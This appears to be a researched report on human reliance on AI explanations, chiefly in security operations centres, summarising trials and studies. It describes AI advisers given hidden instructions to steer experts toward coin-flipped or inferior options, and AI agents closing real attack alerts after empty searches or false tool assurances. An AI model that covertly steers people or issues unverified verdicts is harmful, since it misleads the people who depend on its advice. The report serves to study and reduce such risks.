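When answers appeared without links or explanations, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding links alone cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points. Adding an explanation as well raised it again by almost 9 points, so putting an explanation above the links may remove most of their benefit.

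Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had links but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and they spent about twice as long on each question. Even so, they answered incorrectly 63% of the time when Theta was wrong, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant.

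Several participants wrote that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible. A link from an AI explanation to a log entry could have the same effect on an analyst who never opens it.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which is about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions were in explanations for only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference.

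A contradiction is real evidence of an error, unlike length or a confident tone. But these explanations came from a 2024 model, and newer models may contradict themselves less often.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In all these experiments, people read a finished answer. Professionals increasingly work with AI agents that carry out many steps of a task and offer opinions along the way. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the usual assumption is that the agent does the technical work while the expert makes the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested that assumption in a randomised trial.

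For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused an outcome. Participants spent about an hour using Claude Code, a coding agent, to analyse synthetic data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms, then recommend whether to extend or end it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions they faced during the analysis.

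| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting for differences in levels | Difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | End the programme | Extend it |

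For each decision and each participant, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from participants, to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant guessed that the agent had these instructions.

On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have matched the coin flip about half the time. Suppose the agent settled some share of the decisions, and participants made the rest on their own and matched the coin in half of those:

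share settled by the agent + (1 − share) ÷ 2 = 0.86, so the share is 0.72

This agrees with the researchers' main estimate. Participants were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position. In 39%, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had already chosen a side also switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The experiment with Greek teachers suggests that a colleague who spoke first might have had a similar effect.

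None of this counts as overreliance, because an expert could defend either option in each decision and no participant was wrong to choose the one the agent supported. The 86% match does show that the agent influenced the decisions, because a coin flip determined which option it supported. A participant who always preferred crop yield per hectare was as likely to get an agent that opposed this measure as one that supported it, so shared training or common sense can't explain the match.

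This kind of influence can still lead to errors when the AI promotes a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people took advice on purchases and personal problems. Each problem had one best option and three inferior ones, and some of the AI advisers had hidden instructions to promote an inferior one. These advisers made the odds of people preferring the inferior option roughly five to eight times higher, yet at least three quarters of participants still called them helpful.

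### From small choices to a recommendation

In Anthropic's trial, the agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Participants were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). The implied 95% confidence interval is roughly −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or substantial.

The agent may have had more effect indirectly. The coin flips for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The analysis was exploratory and covered 50 people, but the mechanism is plausible. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, the cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Choices about what to measure and which farms to count can move an estimate across that threshold, and the recommendation then follows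 almost automatically.

Investigating an alert involves similar choices. An agent might compare a finance laptop with other finance laptops or with the whole company, search the last day of logs or the last month, and treat a failed login on another machine as related or separate. Each choice can be reasonable, and together they can determine whether the activity looks unusual.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which gives less protection against choosing an analysis for its results than earlier registration would. The 72-point effect is unlikely to depend on the choice of analysis, but the result for the recommendation might, because it is close to the usual threshold for significance. The trial also had only one task. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis.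 SOC analysts who know their own network may hold firmer views, though the participants who had already taken a side often gave it up.

The most important limit is that the researchers told the agent to take sides. An agent in ordinary use might present both options more evenly, but it would probably still have preferences. KIberblick reports that without these instructions, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Nearly everyone who used it would therefore get an agent with the same preferences, whereas the trial spread them evenly by coin flip.

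Working with the agent also seems to have had large benefits. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. It also reports a median time of 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. If the two groups were comparable, banning the agent to protect independent judgment would make analyses slower and much worse.

According to the same account, experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Expertise seems to help more when the AI's work can be plainly wrong. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who did a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often left part of the test unfinished to examine the agent's output. An expert can find an invalid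 solution by checking it, but when the agent's choice is defensible there is no error to find, so the expert has to think of the alternative instead.

### Borrowed reasons in case notes

After the task, Anthropic's researchers asked participants to justify their choices. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent at all. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. Participants still recalled most of their decisions accurately.

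Someone who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will normally describe the merits of that measure, not who first suggested it, so the participants weren't necessarily hiding anything. Repeating an argument also doesn't prove that a person accepted it without thinking, because a careful person can find a good argument convincing too. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Written justifications don't show which happened either, which is a problem for anyone who uses them to check that a review took place.

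A SOC usually requires analysts to record why they closed an alert. In the laptop case, the note might read "Command matches deployment tool, laptop due for update, known server." An analyst could write this after checking all three claims or after only reading the AI's explanation. In an invented example, 80% of analysts who checked the claims and 90% of those who didn't check would write a note that repeats the AI's reasons.

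likelihood ratio = P(note if the analyst checked) ÷ P(note if not) = 0.80 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.89

A supervisor who thought there was a 50% chance that the analyst had checked should lower that estimate to 47% after reading the note. Although the note is well written and relevant, it is almost worthless as evidence of independent review. It would be better evidence if it included something missing from the AI's explanation, such as the name of the program that started the command, unless the AI had access to the log and drafted the note itself.

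KIberblick reports that the researchers draw the same conclusion about signatures, which organisations treat as proof that a person judged independently. Asking analysts how much they relied on the AI won't solve the problem because, as Turner points out, people's own accounts of its influence are incomplete. The weak correlation between reported and actual reliance described earlier supports this.

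A second reviewer's approval adds less evidence than it appears to if both reviewers used the same agent. If two analysts separately close the laptop alert for the same three reasons, but both got those reasons from an agent that nearly always makes the same choices, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. A supervisor may still take it as strong evidence that the alert was harmless.

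## How security analysts use AI explanations

Several programs handle an alert before a SOC analyst reads the AI explanation of it, and an error in any of them can end up in that explanation. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from across the organisation and runs detection rules on them. Other software then looks up background information on the machines and people involved, a step known as enrichment. An AI system summarises the result and suggests a verdict, and the analyst closes or escalates the alert.

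| Stage | What happens to the laptop alert | How an error can enter | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A rule flags the encoded PowerShell command | No rule matches the command, so no alert appears | Someone who searches the logs without waiting for an alert |
| Enrichment | Software adds the laptop's owner, its update group and the server's reputation | A record is out of date, or a search covers the wrong hour | The analyst, by opening the original records |
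| AI summary | A model writes "benign" and gives three reasons | The model leaves out the email attachment or repeats another tool's mistake | The analyst, by reading the process log |
| Analyst's verdict | The analyst accepts "benign" | The analyst checks none of the reasons | A colleague who looks at the same logs |
| Closure | The analyst writes a note and closes the ticket | The note repeats the AI's reasons | Someone who reopens the case, if anyone does |

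Mistakes that lead analysts to escalate an alert are easier to catch than mistakes that lead them to dismiss it. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of SOC analysts into three tiers. Tier 1 triages alerts, tier 2 investigates the ones that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 hunts for threats that triggered no alert. A tier 2 analyst will probably catch a wrong "malicious" verdict, though checking it wastes time, but an alert wrongly judged "benign" may never get past tier 1.

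### Triage without AI

Analysts often can't explain their verdicts even when no AI is involved. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six recent cases from that SOC. The analysts had 30 minutes, with their normal tools, to classify the cases as real or false alarms and explain each verdict in their own words. They couldn't use AI, which was already the norm at this SOC.

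| Case | Correct verdicts out of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan (false alarm) | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic that a firewall rule allows (false alarm) | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's control server (real) | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check (false alarm) | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated packets from unstable Wi-Fi (false alarm) | 9 | 3 |
| Quarantined PowerShell script (real) | 10 | 4 |

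Of the 72 verdicts, 60 were correct (83%). The analysts explained 57 of the correct verdicts, and 22 of those explanations (39%) identified the actual cause, though the case-by-case figures add up to 23. Many of the other explanations were vague, and some just copied the alert's name or the SIEM's output, so analysts were already taking explanations from their tools before they had AI to write them.

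The 83% score is less impressive than it looks, because four of the six cases were false alarms and an analyst who answered "false alarm" every time would have scored 67%. The score may also be too high. The Windows connectivity check is a false alarm in the paper's list of cases but a true alarm according to a footnote, because the machine should never have produced that traffic. If the footnote is right, only 54 verdicts were correct, or 75%.

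Moosmann and colleagues identified three top performers, who had looked at several log fields, compared the SIEM with the database of the organisation's machines, and searched for related patterns. One of the three weakest finished in 18 minutes and expressed high confidence without having opened the detailed fields. Neither confidence nor experience matched the quality of participants' explanations. One participant with over ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another with a low opinion of their own ability gave several good explanations.

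The comparison is weak evidence that the top performers' habits work, though the habits sound sensible. Two of the three top performers gave only two correct explanations each, and a fourth analyst with the same scores as those two wasn't counted as a top performer.

The researchers conclude that the analysts relied mostly on intuition. They also consider it possible that some knew their reasons but explained them badly, since each case allowed only about five minutes and analysts rarely practise writing such explanations. Participants also complained that information was missing when it was in the logs or the database. Enrichment that displays the relevant record might help these participants more than a paragraph of reasoning.

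An AI system could easily supply the explanations that these analysts struggled to write. The tickets would look better, but supervisors would no longer see the vague notes that had let them tell when an analyst hadn't understood an alert.

### What analysts want from an explanation

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24: nine from tier 1, eleven from tier 2 and four from tier 3. They showed participants sample dashboards and explanations and asked which they would find useful. During triage, analysts wanted the main indicators and the next steps, and several said they would skip anything longer. Analysts trusted explanations more if the text referred to their own organisation, for example by mentioning an earlier phishing campaign against it.

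The most worrying result is that participants were willing to accept less accurate AI output if the reasons seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One analyst reasoned that extra information that was 60% accurate would still save time about 60% of the time, and that experience would show when it was wrong. This may be true of a tool that suggests where to look, but it is a poor argument for accepting "benign" verdicts, because the harm from a wrong verdict far outweighs the few minutes a correct one saves, and a SOC rarely learns which ones were wrong.

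These were stated preferences, and nobody observed the participants accepting wrong verdicts. *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers et al., 2026) measured decisions instead. In the study, 139 people with security knowledge used an AI's help to decide which internet domains to block. Explanations did not improve performance, and participants who received them reported lower trust in the AI. Interviews and comments suggested that people applied their own criteria, and that seeing the AI's cutoff made them doubt it.

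The two studies are consistent if people like explanations that mention familiar facts but don't make better decisions because of them. They may also have tested different things, since analysts in the earlier study asked for facts about their own organisation, while participants in the later one saw how the AI made its decisions. Lower trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because performance should have risen if participants had become suspicious mainly of wrong verdicts. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, a study in a simulated SOC, reports that the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could make analysts rely on the AI too much or remain sceptical of it.

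### Which work analysts give to AI

Analysts seem to be more cautious in practice than their stated preferences suggest. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), from Australia's national science agency, describes a ten-month trial at the security company eSentire. The 45 analysts in the trial asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or about seven each per month, mostly for routine tasks such as interpreting technical data and editing text. They made the important judgement calls themselves, according to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*.

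*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 892 Reddit posts from December 2022 to September 2025. Posters mostly described using language models to support their own decisions, less often triage systems in which a person approves the AI's work, and only rarely ones that act alone. Many reported gains in efficiency but complained about unreliable answers and the time it took to check them. Nearly all the posts (863) came from a single forum, and the researchers couldn't verify that the posters worked in security.

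Routine tasks and judgement calls are harder to separate than these accounts suggest. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which 31% of analysts' queries at a security provider were about understanding commands. An analyst who asks a model what the encoded command on the laptop does is asking for technical help, but an answer that it installs an update more or less decides the case.

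Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations about their hopes and worries about AI between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for reports and summaries but rejected them for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. SOC staff have traditionally complained about false alarms, but these participants worried more about missing real attacks as they delegated more to AI. Overreliance was a central concern, but the researchers had shown every participant a list of five risks that included it, so it is hard to know how many would have raised it unprompted. Participants were willing to adopt the technology despite their concerns because they felt competition left them little choice.

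A small experiment suggests that how much AI helps might depend on the difficulty of the task. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave the same security exercises to two groups of master's students, 11 without AI and 10 who could use any language model. The group with language models did better on most of the easier exercises. For example, 88% of them recognised that a legitimate email was not phishing, compared with 18% of the others. But on one hard question about defence strategies, several students with language models chose the wrong strategy.

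The researchers connect this to automation bias, but they don't report what the models had suggested, so the students may have made the mistake on their own. Students also sometimes worked without the model when it was available. The groups had only about ten people each and differed in average age by more than four years, so the result is a reason to run a larger experiment with working analysts.

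### How analysts correct an AI's draft

Experienced analysts find many errors when their task is to correct an AI's text. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) worked with 18 security analysts at Google, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. The researchers chose 50 closed incidents and had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, summarise the original investigators' notes.

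Analysts first compared the AI's summary of an incident with the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the colleague's in 61% of 211 comparisons. They found important details missing from the AI's summary in 35% of comparisons and factual errors in 42%, whereas they criticised the accuracy of the human summary in only 4%. But in 41% of comparisons, they praised the AI's summary for including relevant details, many of which the human summary lacked.

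In one case, security software stopped only the second stage of a malware attack, after the first had run, but an AI summary implied that the software had blocked the malware before it could run. The investigation was already over, so the error could only mislead later readers. In triage, the same error could lead an analyst to close an alert about a compromised machine.

In the next part of the study, analysts edited 75 AI drafts into finished summaries, typically changing about 27% of the text. They reported correcting at least a few factual errors in 44 drafts and none in 27, and gave no answer for the other four. Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average and writing a summary from scratch took 310, but the difference could be due to chance. Some analysts said that checking a bad draft took longer than writing their own.

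Two other analysts then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries, and preferred the edited drafts in 77% of comparisons and the originals in 11%. Some of this advantage may be unrelated to AI, because the originals were shorter and came from ordinary working days, while participants in the study were told to write complete, correct and concise summaries. The 67 summaries that participants wrote from scratch under the same instructions would have made a fairer comparison. The preference also doesn't show how many of the AI's errors the editors missed.

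This is still one of the more encouraging results on human review. The analysts had the investigators' notes, knew their task was to find mistakes, and had no queue of alerts waiting. A tier 1 analyst who reads an AI summary during triage has none of these advantages, although newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

### Decisions that analysts can defend later

A SOC analyst also has to consider what happens if a decision is wrong. Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral candidate in management, interviewed 32 security professionals about this. According to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a summary that AI wrote and university staff edited, the interviewees considered whether an AI's conclusion was convincing enough to act on and whether they could later justify the decision to regulators, lawyers or auditors. When they disagreed with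 the AI, their organisations used second opinions, dual approvals and written reasons for overriding it.

An earlier paper, *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity* (Singh and Mulgund, 2025), drew on 12 interviews and introduced the term "explanation load" for the work of reading and verifying an AI's reasons. AI may leave analysts with fewer alerts, but each one comes with confidence scores, highlighted features and a record of sources to examine.

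A decision that is easy to defend may still be wrong. An analyst might sense that the laptop alert is suspicious but be unable to say why, while the AI gives three clear reasons to close it. Closing the alert is easy to document. Escalating it requires a written reason, which the analyst doesn't have, and the analyst may have to apologise to tier 2 for wasting their time. This could happen often, since the 12 European analysts usually reached the right verdict but couldn't explain it. Requiring written reasons only when analysts disagree with the AI makes the problem worse.

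An analyst who expects an audit may instead check more carefully, or escalate a doubtful alert so that someone else shares the responsibility. Interviews can show that analysts think about audits and responsibility, but not how often these concerns change a verdict or in which direction.

### When the AI relies on another tool

An AI system that triages alerts also uses automated tools, and it can rely on them too much. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested five common AI agent designs on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity, 225 of them related to an attack. For each alert, the agent decided what to search for in a SIEM and then closed or escalated it. Every design closed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts.

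The agents were especially likely to close attack-related alerts when their searches found nothing. In those investigations, four of the five designs closed at least 88% of such alerts. An empty search can mean that nothing happened, or that the agent looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour. An analyst who reads "no related suspicious activity found" in an explanation needs to see the search itself to judge which is more likely.

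The 40.4% is not a reliable estimate of the share of intrusions that such agents would miss. Of the 225 attack-related alerts, 220 came from two rules about web-server errors, and those rules produced no harmless alerts in the test. Someone who escalated every alert from the two rules and closed everything else would have missed five, or 2.2%. Most of the alerts also concerned someone scanning a website for weaknesses, not breaking in. The test is better evidence of how agents respond when a search finds nothing than of how many attacks they would miss in a different network.

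Asking the agent to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. On review, one design corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. The agent often just reinterpreted evidence it already had. An explanation that mentions a second check is therefore little reassurance if the same model did both the original analysis and the check.

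*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) examines what models do when another tool gives them false information. The study used static analysis, in which software examines code without running it. It tested 11 model configurations from four vendors on whether they could judge if C or C++ functions contained a security flaw. The test set had 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version.

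Some models also received notes from a static-analysis tool, and the researchers made some of the notes false. A false assurance stated that the flawed version contained the safety check it was missing, and a false alarm stated that the repaired version lacked the check. In both cases, the model also had the code and could check the note against it.

False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often. In a replication on seven other models, false assurances again shifted verdicts further towards their claim than false alarms did, by an average of 0.16 on the researchers' scale (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). The difference partly depends on how the models behave without notes, because a model that already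 flags nearly every function can't flag many more.

A false alarm gives the model something to search for, such as a check that is supposedly missing. The model finds the check and rejects the note. An assurance seems to settle the matter, so the model often doesn't look. Even when the tool was right, its notes improved the models' accuracy by only about 2 points.

Telling the models to treat assurances as unverified claims helped at first but failed in a later test. A separate request to check each note against the code worked better. When one model was then told which notes had failed, its accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 points. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

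The study covered isolated pieces of code, not alerts, but SOC tools produce assurances too. Suppose that 10% of alerts like the one on the laptop are malicious, and that the antivirus software's "clean" result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2. That result lowers the probability of an attack to about 2.2%. The AI then writes that the file is clean, based only on the antivirus result. If the analyst counts the AI's statement as separate evidence of the same strength, the estimate falls to about 0.4% instead of staying at 2.2%. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, the analyst has to know where the AI got each claim.

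### Vulnerability reports written by AI

Software maintainers also do a kind of triage when strangers send them reports of supposed security flaws and they have to decide which to investigate. A language model can write such a report in seconds, with a severity score, a technical explanation and a proposed fix, whether or not the flaw exists.

Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of curl, an open-source project whose data transfer software runs on many kinds of devices, wrote in July 2025 that about 20% of that year's security reports looked like AI-generated junk. Only about 5% of all reports had described a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours, so the team spent 30 to 240 person-hours for every genuine vulnerability. AI was only part of the problem, since most of the false reports were not obvious AI junk.

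Some false reports were easy to reject. One from May 2025 described an attack on HTTP/3, a protocol for web traffic, and named a function that didn't exist. Other false claims take much longer to rule out. If a report says that a function in curl copies data without checking its length, the function may contain no check, and a maintainer has to read all the code that calls it to find out whether the check happens earlier.

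Rejecting everything that came from AI would have been a mistake, though. In September 2025, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems he had found with AI tools. The list led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs. Rogers had chosen good tools and knew how to use them, but a maintainer can't easily tell that from the prose of a single report.

The project stopped paying for vulnerability reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit junk, but it kept accepting reports. Its guidelines allow AI-assisted reports if senders disclose the AI use and check the findings first. By April 2026, Stenberg said the project was receiving less junk but a flood of reports, many of them very good, which took hours of his day. Better AI had made the average report more credible, but the maintainers had no more time to read them.

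### Why a reproducible test is better evidence

A reproducible test is a set of steps or a small program that anyone can run to make the flaw appear. When a report includes one, the maintainer can run it on a clean copy of the software instead of judging how convincing the argument is. The result doesn't depend on how well the report is written or who wrote it.

In an invented example, 5% of reports describe a real flaw. Of these, 95% read well and 80% include a working test that crashes the official version of the software. Of the false reports, 90% read well but only 1% include such a test.

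likelihood ratio of good prose = 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

likelihood ratio of a working test = 0.80 ÷ 0.01 = 80

Good prose raises the probability of a real flaw from 5% to about 5.3%. A working test raises it to about 81%.

The maintainer has to run the test personally, because a language model can invent the crash log in a report. The test should use the unmodified software and an input that an attacker could really supply. Otherwise the bug may be in the test program, for example because it passes curl's code a value that the documentation forbids. Since the test comes from a stranger, the maintainer should run it on an isolated machine.

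A good test also shows whether a fix works, since it should fail before the fix and pass afterwards. It doesn't show how much harm the flaw could do, and a crash isn't always a security problem. A report may still be true if the test doesn't reproduce the flaw, because some flaws appear only on certain systems or when two events happen at almost the same moment. A project that rejects every report without a test will lose some real findings. But AI can help write tests as well as prose, so the requirement burdens honest reporters less than it used to.

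Security analysts usually can't rerun an attack to check whether it happened. Instead, they can search the stored logs, and anyone who repeats the search will get the same entries. When an AI explanation includes the search, the analyst can confirm in seconds that, for example, an email attachment started a command on a laptop. But no single search can confirm a "benign" verdict, so the analyst still has to decide how many searches are enough.

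## When an investigation ends

An analyst should run another search on an alert as long as the search will save more, on average, than it costs. Decision theorists call that average saving the value of information. It grows with the chance of an intrusion, with the harm a missed intrusion would do, and with the share of intrusions the search would reveal.

### What the next check is worth

Suppose an alert has a 4% chance of being a real intrusion. If it is real and the analyst closes it, the organisation will lose 500 hours of work. A further check takes one hour, detects 80% of intrusions and never raises a false alarm.

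expected saving = 0.04 × 0.80 × 500 = 16 hours

The check takes one hour, so the analyst should run it. Stopping is justified only when the expected saving is less than one hour, which happens when the chance of an intrusion is below 1 ÷ (0.80 × 500), or 0.25%.

If the check finds nothing, the chance of an intrusion falls, and so does the value of checking again. The table's values hold if each new check is as good as the first and can catch intrusions that the earlier ones missed, which repeating the same search would not do.

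| Checks that found nothing | Chance of an intrusion | Expected saving from one more check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 16 hours |
| 1 | 0.83% | 3.3 hours |
| 2 | 0.17% | 0.7 hours |

The analyst can therefore close the alert after two clean checks but not after one.

An AI explanation could replace both checks only if it were very strong evidence. Lowering the chance that an alert is malicious from 4% to 0.25% means moving the odds from 1:24 to 1:399, so the explanation would need to be about 17 times likelier to appear with a benign alert than with a malicious one (399 ÷ 24 ≈ 16.6). If a model writes an equally fluent explanation for every "benign" verdict, right or wrong, its explanations provide no such evidence. The "benign" verdict itself in the first laptop example was only about three times likelier for harmless alerts than for malicious ones. It would lower the chance from 4% to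 1.3%, and the one-hour check would still save about five hours.

A long queue changes whether a second check is worthwhile, because the hour it takes could go to another alert. An analyst with eight hours and sixty alerts like this one should do eight first checks, each worth 16 hours, rather than any second checks, each worth 3.3 hours. Leaving an alert at 0.83% is then the best use of the shift. But the investigation has ended because the SOC has too few analysts, and the ticket should record that reason instead of "benign".

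An analyst who uses the rule to weigh only the next check can also stop too soon. Identifying the account that ran a command may not reveal an intrusion by itself, but it may show the analyst where to search next.

The formal ancestor of such rules is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War for inspecting military supplies. Inspectors had usually decided in advance how many items to test. Under Wald's method, they multiply the likelihood ratios of the observations as these come in, and stop when the product crosses one of two limits. In the terms of triage:

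escalate when the product ≥ (1 − miss rate) ÷ false-alarm rate

close when the product ≤ miss rate ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

A SOC willing to miss 1% of intrusions and escalate 5% of harmless alerts would escalate when the combined likelihood ratio reaches about 20 and close at about 0.01. Each clean check in the example has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, so three would close an alert (0.2³ = 0.008). This answer differs from the earlier two because Wald's limits depend on the error rates the SOC will tolerate, not on the cost of a check. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Their proof assumes independent observations of the same kind, which logs rarely provide. Setting the limits before seeing the evidence is still useful in a SOC because a persuasive explanation then can't change them.

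### How people stop in practice

Analysts don't usually calculate any of this. The economist Herbert Simon argued in 1956 that people often satisfice, meaning they take the first option that meets some minimum standard. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested this in 2011 by having people choose among sums of money written as arithmetic problems. Most checked the options one at a time, stopped at the first that was good enough, and adjusted their standard to the task.

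Satisficing can be sensible, and the 0.25% line is itself a minimum standard. In triage, much depends on what the analyst accepts as good enough. An analyst who wants an explanation that fits the alert can stop at the first innocent one, which the AI supplies immediately, but one who wants evidence that would be hard to find if there were an intruder has to keep looking.

Doctors use the term premature closure for settling on a diagnosis and no longer considering reasonable alternatives. In a 2005 study of 100 diagnostic errors in internal medicine, Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon found that it was the most common single cause. Because the study included only errors, it left out doctors who stopped just as early and were right, so it can't show how often stopping early leads to an error.

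Radiologists have a related problem called satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes them less likely to report a second. In 1990, Kevin Berbaum and colleagues added simulated nodules to chest X-rays that already showed other abnormalities, and radiologists then detected fewer of the original ones. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) cites eye-tracking research in which radiologists often looked directly at the second abnormality and still didn't report it. Some of these errors therefore happen during the search, not because radiologists were satisfied and stopped looking, as the name suggests. A SOC analyst who has explained one odd event could likewise open the log entry that matters and assume it has the same explanation, and the investigation would still look thorough if judged by the number of entries opened.

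Motivation also affects how long people search. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski calls the desire for any definite answer over uncertainty the "need for closure". In his 1987 experiment with Ofra Mayseless, participants tried to identify digits that flashed up too briefly to read easily, and could look again as often as they liked. Those who had heard that forming clear-cut opinions was a sign of intelligence took the fewest looks. Those who had been promised a reward for accuracy took the most, and a control group fell in between. The reward also made each extra look more valuable, which may explain part of the difference. A manager who ranks analysts by tickets closed per shift probably discourages extra looks both by increasing the analysts' need for closure and by making each look less worthwhile to them.

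### Clarity as a signal to stop

In *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives a reason to expect that a good explanation could end an investigation. People have limited time and attention and can't pursue most questions to the end, so they need a quick way to tell when they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they often go by feeling, continuing while they are confused and moving on when things feel clear. This feeling of clarity normally comes with understanding, but people can have it without understanding. Anything that easily produces it can therefore end an inquiry before the flaws come to light.

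The two main parts of the feeling, in Nguyen's account, are the moment when scattered facts fit together and then being able to easily explain further facts and pass the explanation on. Three sentences about the laptop alert could produce both, since they account for the command, its timing and the server, and give the analyst something to write in the ticket.

Nguyen applies the argument to conspiracy theories and to the numerical targets of bureaucracies. Nguyen mostly imagines a deliberate manipulator, whose story can be clearer than an honest person's because it doesn't have to be true. But the argument doesn't require bad intent. Nguyen's comparison is an excellent pastry shop, which is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat healthily, although the baker means no harm. A model trained to write explanations that people like could be a hostile environment for an analyst in the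 same way.

People clearly have to stop investigating somewhere, though Nguyen notes that they could use a threshold set in advance instead of a feeling. Research has also established that people can feel they understand something when they don't, as with the zips and flush toilets described earlier. The argument's weakest premise is that feeling they understand makes people stop. Nguyen supports it partly with the fluency experiments, but those measured whether people believed a statement, and someone can believe a statement and still check it. Nguyen concedes that easy reading alone may seem too slight a reason to abandon an important question, and calls the account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. A direct test would be to give analysts clear and muddled versions of the same facts, then count the log entries they opened.

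Nguyen suggests that clarity can lower a question's priority without ending the inquiry outright. An analyst might intend to return to the laptop alert after the other sixty and never get to it.

Nguyen also argues that people correct an unreliable shortcut when its failures are obvious, as when a new bridge falls down. Failures in a SOC are rarely that obvious, because the SOC seldom learns which of its closed alerts were real intrusions.

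### Whether explanations shorten the search

People who make fewer checks after reading an AI's explanation may have learned enough that another check isn't worth the effort, or they may be stopping too early. To tell which, researchers need to record the checks and know the right answers. If people skip checks mainly when the AI is right, the explanation is saving them wasted effort.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment with 208 online participants. Each participant saw eight claims with an AI's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened on the same screen. The AI was wrong about half the claims. For each claim, participants decided whether to stop investigating by choosing either to use the AI's prediction or to "do more research".

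| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the AI's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |

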